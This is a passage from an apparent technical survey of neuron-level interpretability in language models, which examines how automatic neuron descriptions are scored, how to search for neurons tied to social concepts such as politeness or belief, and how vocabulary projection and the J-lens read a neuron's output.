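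Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the described neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test on numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, none of which is a social concept. In most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions linked to the concept had about as much effect as random neurons, though for numbers they had more. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words had a much larger effect, but hundreds of them had to be changed, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

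### Descriptions for every neuron in a Llama model

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce improved on OpenAI's procedure in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for strong positive and strong negative activations. They used one model to write 25 candidate descriptions for each, then trained a smaller model to simulate neurons and used it to select the best candidate. The work cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total.

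Comparing the scores of candidate descriptions can help show whether a neuron responds to a word or an idea. For neuron 8883 in the last layer, a description about stability, reliability and quality scored 0.08, while one listing fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Someone who had seen only the word "stable" among the top texts might well have chosen the first description. Comparing "apologies" with "the word 'sorry'" would be equally useful if the test included texts for which the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

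On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and those by a human expert, who could revise each description after seeing its score, averaged 0.55. When an ordinary Llama model predicted the firing instead of the trained one, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the scores evidently depend heavily on the predictor. They are therefore not directly comparable with the average of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, which is also a different model and was tested on different texts.

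Choi and colleagues chose and scored the candidate descriptions on 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones, so the scores mostly measure how well a description fits a neuron's strongest activations. They acknowledge that the descriptions may not hold for weaker activations. They also found "bible" neurons that are active on texts with no connection to the Bible. A description of a neuron's inputs can also miss what the neuron contributes. For example, Shone and Dunlap point out that the Transluce description of the Llama neuron that adds "John" does not mention John.

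### Sanity checks for the scores

In the table for the spouse neuron, the description "relationships" is right for 98.8% of tokens, counting the 6,000 on which the neuron fires as predicted and the 9,876,000 on which it stays inactive as predicted. A description that fits no text would be right for 99%. Accuracy on ordinary text is therefore nearly meaningless for a neuron that seldom fires.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for this kind of failure in 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They started from a correct description and the texts that fit it. In the missing labels test, they removed about half of these texts at random, as if the description were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random texts until about twice as many counted as fitting, as if it were too broad. A sound score should fall both times. These are the percentages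 of neurons, averaged over several image and language models, for which it did:

| Score | Falls when the description is too narrow | Falls when the description is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings that fit the description | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of fitting texts on which the neuron fires | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation on top and random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% |
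| Correlation on an ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only the last two of these scores pass, along with three others that Oikarinen and colleagues tested. People who read the top texts and ask whether a description fits are in effect measuring the first row's score. That check can't detect when a description is too broad, since "people" would fit the top texts of a spouse neuron as well as "spouses" does.

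Correlation passes the test on an ordinary sample of texts. It fails when the sample mixes the texts that activate a neuron most with random ones, as in Bills and colleagues' work and, in a similar form, Choi and colleagues'. This agrees with the audit, where descriptions that were too broad still got high scores.

Oikarinen and colleagues also warn against testing a description only on texts written to fit it, because this favours descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all spouses and the description is "wives", every generated text about a wife will activate the neuron, and the test will miss that husbands activate it too.

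### Several meanings in one neuron

A single description will also be too narrow if it names only one of several things a neuron responds to. *NeuronScope* addresses this by having language models write a long first description, break it into separate conditions, and group the conditions by meaning. For each group, a model revises the description over about five rounds, using the score from each round to write the next version.

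The method found about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the Llama model and about 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The revisions raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, with the average in layer 5 of Qwen3-4B rising from 0.489 to 0.589. These gains don't show that the groups match divisions inside the model. The number of meanings depends on how finely the models split the first description and on which conditions the clustering puts together.

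A neuron that fires on spouses, law partners and dancing partners would probably get three descriptions from *NeuronScope*, because the texts are about different things. Tigges and colleagues instead trace which earlier neurons cause each firing and which later neurons use it, then group firings with similar connections into "modes". The partner neuron would have one mode if the same earlier neurons activated it in all three cases and the same later neurons used its output.

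### Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6

In a November 2026 study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues tested the view that neurons are unsuitable units for interpretability. They found evidence against three ways they thought this view could be right: single neurons might have no identifiable role, their strongest activations might occur on texts too varied for any short description, or no description might be precise enough to predict their activations.

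Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called the router selects which experts to use for each token. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts. This removed the weakest 92.2% of activations and increased prediction error by 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence on later parts of the model when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

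This helps answer whether strong activations matter most, but it doesn't justify relying on short lists of top texts. The invented spouse neuron fires on 1% of tokens, so all 100,000 of its firings lie above the 97th percentile. These include the 90,000 weakest, of which only 3% concern relationships.

Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming share of their effect. The rest had a few modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important firings serve only a few functions.

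To write the descriptions, they used agents, which are language models that can run experiments of their own. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Detection: a judge model received a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire in it. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted a neuron's activations token by token in passages where the neuron is strongly active. The predicted activations undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that it was possible to undo.
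- Writing: a model used the description to write texts that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it weights errors in the predicted activations by how much they affect the model. For example, if switching off a neuron raises the prediction error by 0.010, and 0.008 of this can be undone, a recovery of 73% means that the predicted activations reduce the error by about 0.0058. The result is also stronger than the evidence from GPT-2 XL, where most descriptions predicted the activations poorly.

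The writing test can use text that no corpus contains, and passing it shows that the description identifies something that makes the neuron fire. But a description can pass with a single successful text, even if it also covers many texts that leave the neuron inactive. For a supposed partner neuron, the model might write "partner" in every sentence. The result would be stronger evidence if the model had to leave out that word.

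None of the three results depends on whether a description names an idea or lists words. If a neuron responds only to the words "wife", "husband" and "partner", a description that lists them could do well on detection, simulation and writing, and one that mentions marriage could do almost as well on ordinary text.

inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far the findings extend, noting in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the expert that works on every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to keep the rise in error at 2.9%.

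The same study covered 23 open models, most of them without experts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model has to keep for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In models like these, a description that holds only for the strongest few percent of activations would leave out much of what the model uses.

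### Why random text is an easy comparison

A judge that is right 95% of the time sounds nearly perfect. Suppose that it recognises 95% of the passages on which a neuron fires (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of the others (its specificity), and that the neuron fires on one passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would give these answers:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire |
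|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts firing | 95 | 4,995 |
| Judge predicts no firing | 5 | 94,905 |

The judge predicts firing for 5,090 passages, but the neuron fires on only 95 of them, so the judge's precision is about 2%. To reach a precision of about 49% with the same sensitivity, the judge would have to correctly reject 99.9% of the passages on which the neuron doesn't fire. In a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, precision would be 95%, so the test would not reveal this problem.

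Random passages are also easy to reject. Most are about unrelated topics such as software, sport or cooking, so even a vague description like "close relationships between people" lets the judge tell them apart from passages that activate a partner neuron. If one random passage in 500 used "partner" in a business sense, and the judge wrongly predicted firing on every one of them, its specificity would drop by only 0.2 percentage points, even though it had failed on every passage that could distinguish the word from the idea.

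If two descriptions make the same predictions for nearly every passage in the test, their F1 scores and correlations will be nearly the same, so better scores can't solve this problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a similar point about Goodfire's results and would like to see such methods tried on less familiar text, including gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

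### A harder test for a social description

Researchers call passages that resemble the target but don't belong to it hard negatives. For a neuron described as responding to romantic partners, the most useful are passages with the word "partner" in another sense. A full test also needs the reverse, passages about romantic partners without the word. It could use four groups of 200 passages each, with these invented results:

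| Group | Example | Passages on which the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| Word and idea | "Her partner cooked dinner." | 190 |
| Idea without the word | "The man she shares her life with cooked dinner." | 40 |
| Word without the idea | "The law firm's newest partner cooked dinner." | 150 |
| Neither | "Her plumber cooked dinner." | 4 |

With only the first and last groups, the descriptions "romantic partners" and "the word 'partner'" each give the right prediction for 386 of 400 passages, or 96.5%. With all four groups, "romantic partners" is right for 59.5% of passages and "the word 'partner'" for 87%. This neuron mostly responds to the word, but it also fires on 40 paraphrases, which is too many to ignore. Those firings might come from other words in the paraphrases, such as "life", or from a weaker response to the idea.

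The researcher should report the firing rate for each group, since precision and overall accuracy depend on how many passages each group contains. The researcher also needs a random sample of ordinary text to estimate how often the neuron fires on subjects the four groups don't cover.

In the third group, the context that rules out romance has to come before "partner", since the model reads from left to right. In the second group, the neuron may not fire until the phrase is complete, so the researcher should use the strongest activation in the whole passage. For a gated neuron, the researcher should test positive and negative activations separately. The researcher should use other texts to set the firing threshold beforehand. The passages should come from several sources, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the corpus.

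The same design works for other social concepts. For politeness, "Would you mind closing the window?" is a polite request without the word "please", and "The results did not please investors" uses the word in an unrelated sense. For apology, the pair might be "I should never have shouted at you" and "the sorry state of the roads".

A keyword search is a good control because it only matches words. Shone and Dunlap used one in their work on harmful text. The neurons they chose, partly by their descriptions, generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some neurons therefore respond to more than a short list of words could capture. A neuron for partnership should likewise outperform a search for "partner", "wife" and "husband", especially on the second and third groups.

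An even harder test would use an invented word. Suppose a passage explains that in a certain village, a person's "velk" is whoever they share a home and raise children with. A neuron that responds to the idea of a partner should fire when "velk" appears later in the passage, while one that responds only to familiar words for partners should not.

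## Evidence from searching for neurons that separate social from other text

Researchers can also start from the concept instead of the neuron. To look for politeness neurons, for example, they collect polite and impolite texts, run the model on both sets, and rank every neuron in the model by how well its activation separates them. This method can find neurons that researchers would miss by reading only each neuron's top-activating texts, because those neurons activate most strongly on something unrelated.

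### Scoring one neuron

The simplest score is the mean difference:

score = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

A text has many tokens, so the researcher first has to reduce a neuron's activations to one number per text, for example by averaging them or taking the value at the last token.

Another option is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from activations whether a text has the concept. A probe that uses only one neuron is a threshold on that neuron's activation. For example, it labels a text polite if the activation is above the threshold, or below it if the neuron's activation is lower on polite texts. The researcher sets the threshold on some texts and measures accuracy or F1 on others.

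The mean difference and the probe can disagree, as they do for these two invented neurons:

| | Activation on four polite requests | Activation on four blunt requests | Mean difference | Requests the best threshold gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 1.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Neuron B | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 5 of 8 |

Neuron B has the larger mean difference because of one very high value, and it doesn't react to the other three polite requests. A t-statistic avoids this problem by dividing the mean difference by its standard error. It is about 17 for neuron A and 1 for neuron B.

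### The sentiment neuron

The best-known result of such a search comes from a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a network trained to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one byte at a time and carried forward a state of 4,096 numbers, or units. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews using the final state, with a penalty that favoured using few units, and one unit stood out.

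A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 or −1 during text generation, the network produced reviews with the matching sentiment, though some negative ones also contained positive sentences. They suggested that this unit contained almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

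That doesn't follow from the two percentages, because the other units could hold the same information a second time. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked by removing the unit from the classifier's input and training the classifier again:

| Units available to the classifier | Accuracy on short film reviews | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
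| all | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| all except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| only the sentiment unit | 88.5% | 91.5% |

The classifier worked almost as well without the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most classified the short reviews better than the sentiment unit alone did. But they removed the unit only from the classifier, not the network, so their result doesn't conflict with the unit's effect on the text the network generates.

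They also found that the final state depends heavily on the last word. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%, which is close to guessing. One that used each unit's average over the whole review stayed at about 89%. A search for politeness that looked only at the last token could fail in the same way if many of the polite texts ended in "please".

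Sentiment is also not a social concept in the sense used here, since a review of a hammock can be positive or negative without involving any relation between people. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* later found that transformers carry most of the information about sentiment in a single direction in activation space, which need not line up with any one neuron.

### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, carried out a much broader search in transformers. They took more than 100 properties of text, such as its language, the part of speech of a word, or a person's occupation, and looked for them in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their sparse probes could use at most a fixed number of neurons. These are the average F1 scores on texts that they had not used for training, with the best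 layer chosen for each model and property:

| Neurons in the probe | Chosen at random | Chosen by mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 |

The single best neuron separates social from other text far better than a random one, and adding seven more raises the score by only about 0.06. More elaborate ways of choosing neurons improved the score little. One took about 53 seconds instead of 0.3 and reached 0.831 with one neuron.

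A score for a supposed politeness neuron means little without the scores of random neurons on the same texts. In many of the datasets, a fifth of the examples had the property, so a probe that labelled every example positive would score 0.33. The neurons in the random column scored higher than that on average, so a neuron can partly separate two sets of texts without having any special connection to the concept.

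Some of the neurons look very specific. One in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model is active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Similarly, a neuron for the concept "partner" would have to respond differently when the word means a spouse than when it means a law partner.

But none of the properties was a social concept such as trust or politeness, so the average of 0.832 may not hold for social concepts. Small sets of neurons did not work for at least one abstract property. Gurnee and colleagues needed about 1,024 neurons to separate true from false statements of fact with 90% accuracy.

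A neuron can also score highly without being specific to a concept, because the test texts may be too narrow to show what else it responds to. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to phrases containing only one of the two words, and many neurons separated these texts almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, so the phrase seems to be stored across several polysemantic neurons.

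### Units that respond to other people's beliefs

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. The standard test is a story in which someone's belief becomes false, for example because an object moves while they are away. Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, looked for units in language models that respond to such beliefs, by analogy with single neurons in the human brain. In an earlier study, 49 of 212 neurons (23%) recorded from people's frontal cortex changed their activity depending on whether a character's belief was true or false. Some of these neurons may multitask, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single neurons linked to social reasoning identified for first time* (2021), so they may not be purely social.

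Jamali and colleagues tested the language models on 76 stories in matched pairs. In one pair, Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter. The wallet then falls to the floor in one version, and nobody touches it in the other. Both versions end with the question "Where will Charles look for his wallet?" They averaged each unit's values over only the words of the question, which are identical in both versions. They then tested whether each unit's values tended to be higher for one type of story, and counted the unit as responsive if the p-value was below 0.05. The units were entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

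Falcon-40b had the highest share of responsive units, at 6.3% in its best layer. The average for the best layer was 3.9% in models with at least 12 billion parameters and 0.6% in smaller ones.

These figures look no better than chance when compared with 5%, but that is the wrong baseline, even though the threshold was 0.05 and Jamali and colleagues describe no correction for testing so many units. In the early layers of Falcon-40b, no unit passed at all, probably because the two stories in a pair are nearly identical. A unit that doesn't respond to beliefs therefore has almost the same values in both groups. Because the test treats the groups as independent, it lets through far fewer than 5% of such units.

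Jamali and colleagues ran a better comparison, in which they shuffled the words of each story and left the question intact. Significantly fewer units in the large models then passed, which suggests that the responses depended on the stories' content. But shuffling destroys all of that content, including the parts unrelated to belief, and the intact pairs differ in more than belief. The false-belief versions contain phrases such as "is unaware that" and "wasn't looking", so a unit that tracks negation or inattention could also pass.

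The information was easier to read from many units together than from single units. A classifier that used all units in a layer identified the type of story with 81% accuracy in Falcon-40b and an average of 75% in the large models. When the words were shuffled, accuracy averaged 55% across all models.

### How many neurons pass by chance

A language model has so many neurons that some will almost certainly separate any two small sets of texts. Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers with 9,216 neurons each, or 294,912 in all. A researcher might write eight pairs of texts, such as a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, and keep every neuron whose activation differs in the same direction in all eight pairs.

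If a neuron has nothing to do with the difference, its activation is equally likely to be higher on either text of a pair. The probability that it is higher on the eager reply all eight times is (1/2)⁸, or 1/256, and the probability that it is lower all eight times is the same. Together they make 1/128, so about 2,304 neurons would pass by pure chance. Adding more pairs quickly reduces this number:

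| Pairs of texts | Probability that an unrelated neuron passes | Neurons expected to pass by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 128 | 2,304 |
| 12 | 1 in 2,048 | 144 |
| 16 | 1 in 32,768 | 9 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 1 in 8,388,608 | 0.04 |

With eight pairs, a perfect record is therefore no evidence that any particular neuron is social. Searching the 2,304 neurons for one with a sensible description doesn't help either. Among so many, a few will probably have top texts about people, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even in some lists of random sentences.

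### Held-out texts and shuffled labels

The most direct remedy is to test the selected neurons on new pairs. The first eight pairs set the direction in which each neuron should differ, so an unrelated neuron has a 1/256 chance of differing in that direction on all eight new pairs. About 9 of the 2,304 neurons selected by chance would remain, and another eight new pairs would probably eliminate those.

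This strict rule also rejects neurons that do respond to the difference. If 50 of the selected neurons respond to it, and each gets 95% of new pairs right, only about 33 would pass all eight. A better test uses more new pairs, perhaps 100, and allows a few errors. The researcher should also report a neuron's score on the new pairs only, because its score on the original pairs is high partly because it was selected for doing well on them.

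Shuffling the labels checks the search as a whole. The researcher swaps the labels within some of the pairs, so that "eager" includes some guarded replies, and runs the same search again. Eight pairs allow 128 arrangements, counting mirror images as one. Leaving aside ties, every neuron passes under exactly one arrangement, so the average number of passing neurons per arrangement is always 2,304.

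The neuron count can vary widely between arrangements of the labels, because many neurons' activations rise and fall together. Some arrangements might give 500 neurons and others 8,000. If the true labels give 6,000 but ten of the other 127 arrangements give even more, the result is unremarkable, even though 6,000 looks like far more than chance.

Neither check helps when the two sets differ in something besides the concept. If every eager reply is longer than its guarded counterpart, a neuron that tracks length will separate the original pairs and new pairs written in the same way, and will fail under most shuffled labels, as a neuron for eagerness would.

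### Matched texts and confusable concepts

A search for neurons needs hard negatives as much as a test of a description does. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that represents politicians. If the other texts contain only names of people who are not politicians, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If they contain random words, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people.

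For politeness, the target might be "Could you possibly close the window for me?" These invented comparisons become steadily harder:

| Comparison text | What else could separate it from the polite request |
|---|---|
| "The river floods every spring." | requests, questions, or one person addressing another |
| "Close the window." | length, or the form of a question |
| "Could you for once just close the window?" | mainly the irritation in the comparison text |

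The third comparison text has the same opening and word count as the polite request. To rule out irritation as the explanation, the researcher would also need neutral texts and texts that express irritation politely.

Style can cause the same problem when the texts come from different sources. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* found a GPT-2 Small neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It reacts in one direction to "whilst", "London", "favour" and "neighbour", and in the other to "mom", "Texas" and "favor". If a researcher took polite requests from British writers and blunt ones from Americans, this neuron could rank near the top in a search for politeness neurons, and its reaction to "favour" and "neighbour" would make it look social.

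The word "thinks" is a confound of this kind in stories about beliefs. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on 192 versions of 12 stories. Half the versions ended with a phrase such as "thinks the book is in the", and the other half with one such as "goes to get the book from the". Using "thinks" made the models more accurate when the character's belief was false and less accurate when it was true. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often use the word when a belief may be wrong, so it pushes a model towards an answer that contradicts reality. If false-belief stories contain "thinks" more often than the comparison stories, a search may find neurons that respond to the word instead of the belief. Using the word equally often in both sets, as these 192 versions do, removes the problem.

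Even with matched wording, the concept itself may be narrower than what the model represents. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three tasks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- Belief: a character misses an object being moved and still believes it is in the old place.
- Photograph: a photo shows the object in its old place after someone has moved it.
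- Code: in the programming language Python, a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, while a second name for the same list does not.

One study examined attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, instead of neurons. For each of the 1,920 heads, the researchers inserted its output from one prompt into another and measured how far the model's answer shifted. Largely the same heads mattered in all three tasks, which involved beliefs, photographs and code. The correlation between the heads' effects was 0.90 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs.

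These heads seem to detect that a record no longer matches the world, whether the record is in someone's mind, on paper or in a program. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the model also does something specific to beliefs. Researchers who contrasted only true and false beliefs could easily think a neuron represents other minds when it responds to any outdated record. They would catch this mistake by also testing the neuron on stories about outdated photographs or maps.

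When searching for emotion neurons, the variety of the texts seems to matter more than their number. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) searched for neurons that respond to the same emotion across languages. When the examples came from a single language, using more than about 50 didn't help find neurons that transferred to other languages. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) compared four kinds of score for ranking emotion neurons, while *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranked them by how much they add to the residual stream along an emotion's direction. Both projects also altered the neurons they found. Emotions are social concepts only when they concern other people, so a search that mixed anger at a friend with anger at a flat tyre would favour neurons for anger in general.

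### Whether the model uses what the search finds

Even a well-designed search shows only that a neuron's activation contains information about a social concept, not that later layers use it. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that separated women's names from men's, but when they switched off individual neurons of this kind, the model's ability to classify people hardly changed. They suggest that the model may have computed the answer earlier and the neuron only responds to it, or that other neurons may supply the same information.

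In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) searched for belief units in 11 language models by comparing unit activity on 10 stories about false beliefs and 10 about outdated photographs. They ranked the output units of each layer by this comparison and set the top 1% to zero. On three sets of questions about beliefs, this did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing random units or those at the bottom of the ranking. Removing units selected by comparing hard with easy arithmetic lowered accuracy on the belief questions more than removing the supposed belief units did.

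The failure may be due to how the units were selected, since twenty stories are very few for ranking so many. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 100 new stories for each condition, covering false beliefs, intended meaning in conversation, economic games and moral responsibility. It ranked units by a t-statistic and also applied a stricter test that did not simply pool all the stories. With this larger set, it reports causal evidence for units that support reasoning about mental states.

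## Evidence from what a neuron adds to the model's output

The texts that make a neuron fire show what it responds to, but not how it affects the model's output. When the neuron fires, it adds its output vector to the residual stream, which raises the scores of some possible next words and lowers the scores of others. A neuron that fires on "my husband" could make "he" more likely, or "wife", or "divorce". These would be different functions, and a reader couldn't distinguish them from a list of top texts.

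### Reading an output vector

A model computes its scores for the next token by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can put one neuron's contribution through the same step. This method, vocabulary projection, works as follows:

1. Take the neuron's output vector w from the model's weights.
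2. For each token, multiply w entry by entry with the token's unembedding vector and add up the products. This gives one score per token.
3. Sort the tokens by score and read both ends of the list. A positive activation raises the tokens at the top and lowers those at the bottom.
4. Check the sign of the activation on the texts of interest. If it is negative, swap the two ends.

The small neuron in the first section had w = (0.5, −1) and activations of 1.76 and −1.76 on two of its tokens. With four invented word vectors, the projection gives:

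| Word | Unembedding vector | Score | Change at activation 1.76 | Change at activation −1.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | (1, −1) | 1.5 | +2.64 | −2.64 |
| forgive | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| table | (0, 0.2) | −0.2 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| she | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | −2.64 | +2.64 |

Adding 2.64 to the score of "he" multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected word such as "forgive" by e^2.64, or about 14. On the second token, the same neuron favours "she" just as strongly.

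The projection takes one matrix multiplication and uses no text, so unlike top-activating examples, it doesn't depend on the choice of corpus. But it scores only individual tokens, so a concept with no word of its own, such as trust that someone is starting to regain, can show up only through related words.

### From memories to themes

Vocabulary projection of single neurons goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which describes each neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that holds likely continuations.

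They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For every neuron, they compared the highest-scoring token in its projection with the word that actually followed the text that activated it most. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The test is strict because it requires an exact match in a vocabulary of about 270,000 words.

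Some of the matching neurons complete set phrases. One raised "part" more than any other word, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most, as in "owing in large part". A neuron that raised "partner" might similarly only complete phrases such as "business partner" or "sparring partner".

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for themes among each neuron's highest-scoring tokens instead of examining a single word. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for 160 neurons of the same Wikipedia model and 120 neurons of GPT-2, and noted every theme that covered at least four tokens. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the tokens belonged to a theme, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. Themes appeared in all layers,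 including the early ones, where projections rarely match the next word, so a neuron's top tokens can share a clear theme without predicting the next word.

One neuron in the Wikipedia model raised the output scores for "Her", "She", "Their", "they" and "His". These words all refer to people, but their common feature is that they are pronouns.

The figures for random vectors matter in a search for social words because some lists will contain them by chance. Suppose a model has 300,000 neurons and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, of which 300 are social. If the order of each list were random, about 17,500 neurons would have at least one social word among their top 30 tokens, but probably none would have four. But words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a random direction that raises "sorry" will often raise "apologise" too. Lists with several social words will therefore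 turn up by chance more often than this calculation implies, and a researcher can measure how often by projecting random vectors.

### Neurons that reappear in other models

If a neuron's role is an accident of training, it should disappear after retraining from different random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran five such versions of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated most closely with its own. The best of many thousands of candidates will correlate fairly well by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference was more than 0.5.

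By this measure, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. The threshold is arbitrary, and all five versions had the same design and training text, so these shares are weak evidence of how many neurons would reappear in a different kind of model.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many fire on a single word or part of a word, and some on anything that begins with a particular letter. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada. In the later layers, almost all of them have one of three kinds of output:

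| Type of neuron | Effect on the scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | raises a small set of related tokens | years from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression | lowers a small set of related tokens | tokens with an opening bracket |
| Partition | raises one large group and lowers the rest | tokens that begin with a space |

Second-person pronouns are another set of words that these neurons raise or lower. A neuron that does this could help a model address someone, but it could equally help with grammar, and finding it in every version of the model would not show which.

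The texts that activate a suppression neuron can badly mislead a reader about what it does. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons fire much more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, neurons that lower the scores of years fire most often just before a year, perhaps because a year is plausible there but not certain. Someone who read only the texts that most activate a neuron that suppresses "you" would often see "you" come next, and would conclude that the neuron predicts it.

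### The J-lens

Vocabulary projection treats a neuron's output as if it went straight to the final scores. That is reasonable for the last layer, but the output of a neuron in layer 3 passes through all the later layers, which may turn it into something else. Geva, Schuster and colleagues suggested that one reason for the poor matches in early layers is that the vectors there may not encode words in the same way as the unembedding matrix.

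The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula. Leaving out the rescaling before the final step, it amounts to this for a neuron:

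J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over many texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

score of a token = (its unembedding vector) · (J w)

Here h(t) is the residual stream at the neuron's layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how much each entry of the final vector changes when an entry of the earlier vector changes slightly.

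Suppose an early neuron has w = (1, 0), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "forgive" and (0, 1) for "he". Plain projection gives "forgive" a score of 1 and "he" a score of 0. But if the later layers keep the first entry and add three times its value to the second, J w = (1, 3), so the J-lens gives "forgive" a score of 1 and "he" a score of 3.

Plain projection covers only a neuron's direct effect on the next token, while the J-lens also counts its effect on later words. This is useful for social words. After "my husband", the next word is more likely to be "is" or "and" than "he", which tends to come a little later, as in "my husband said he was tired".

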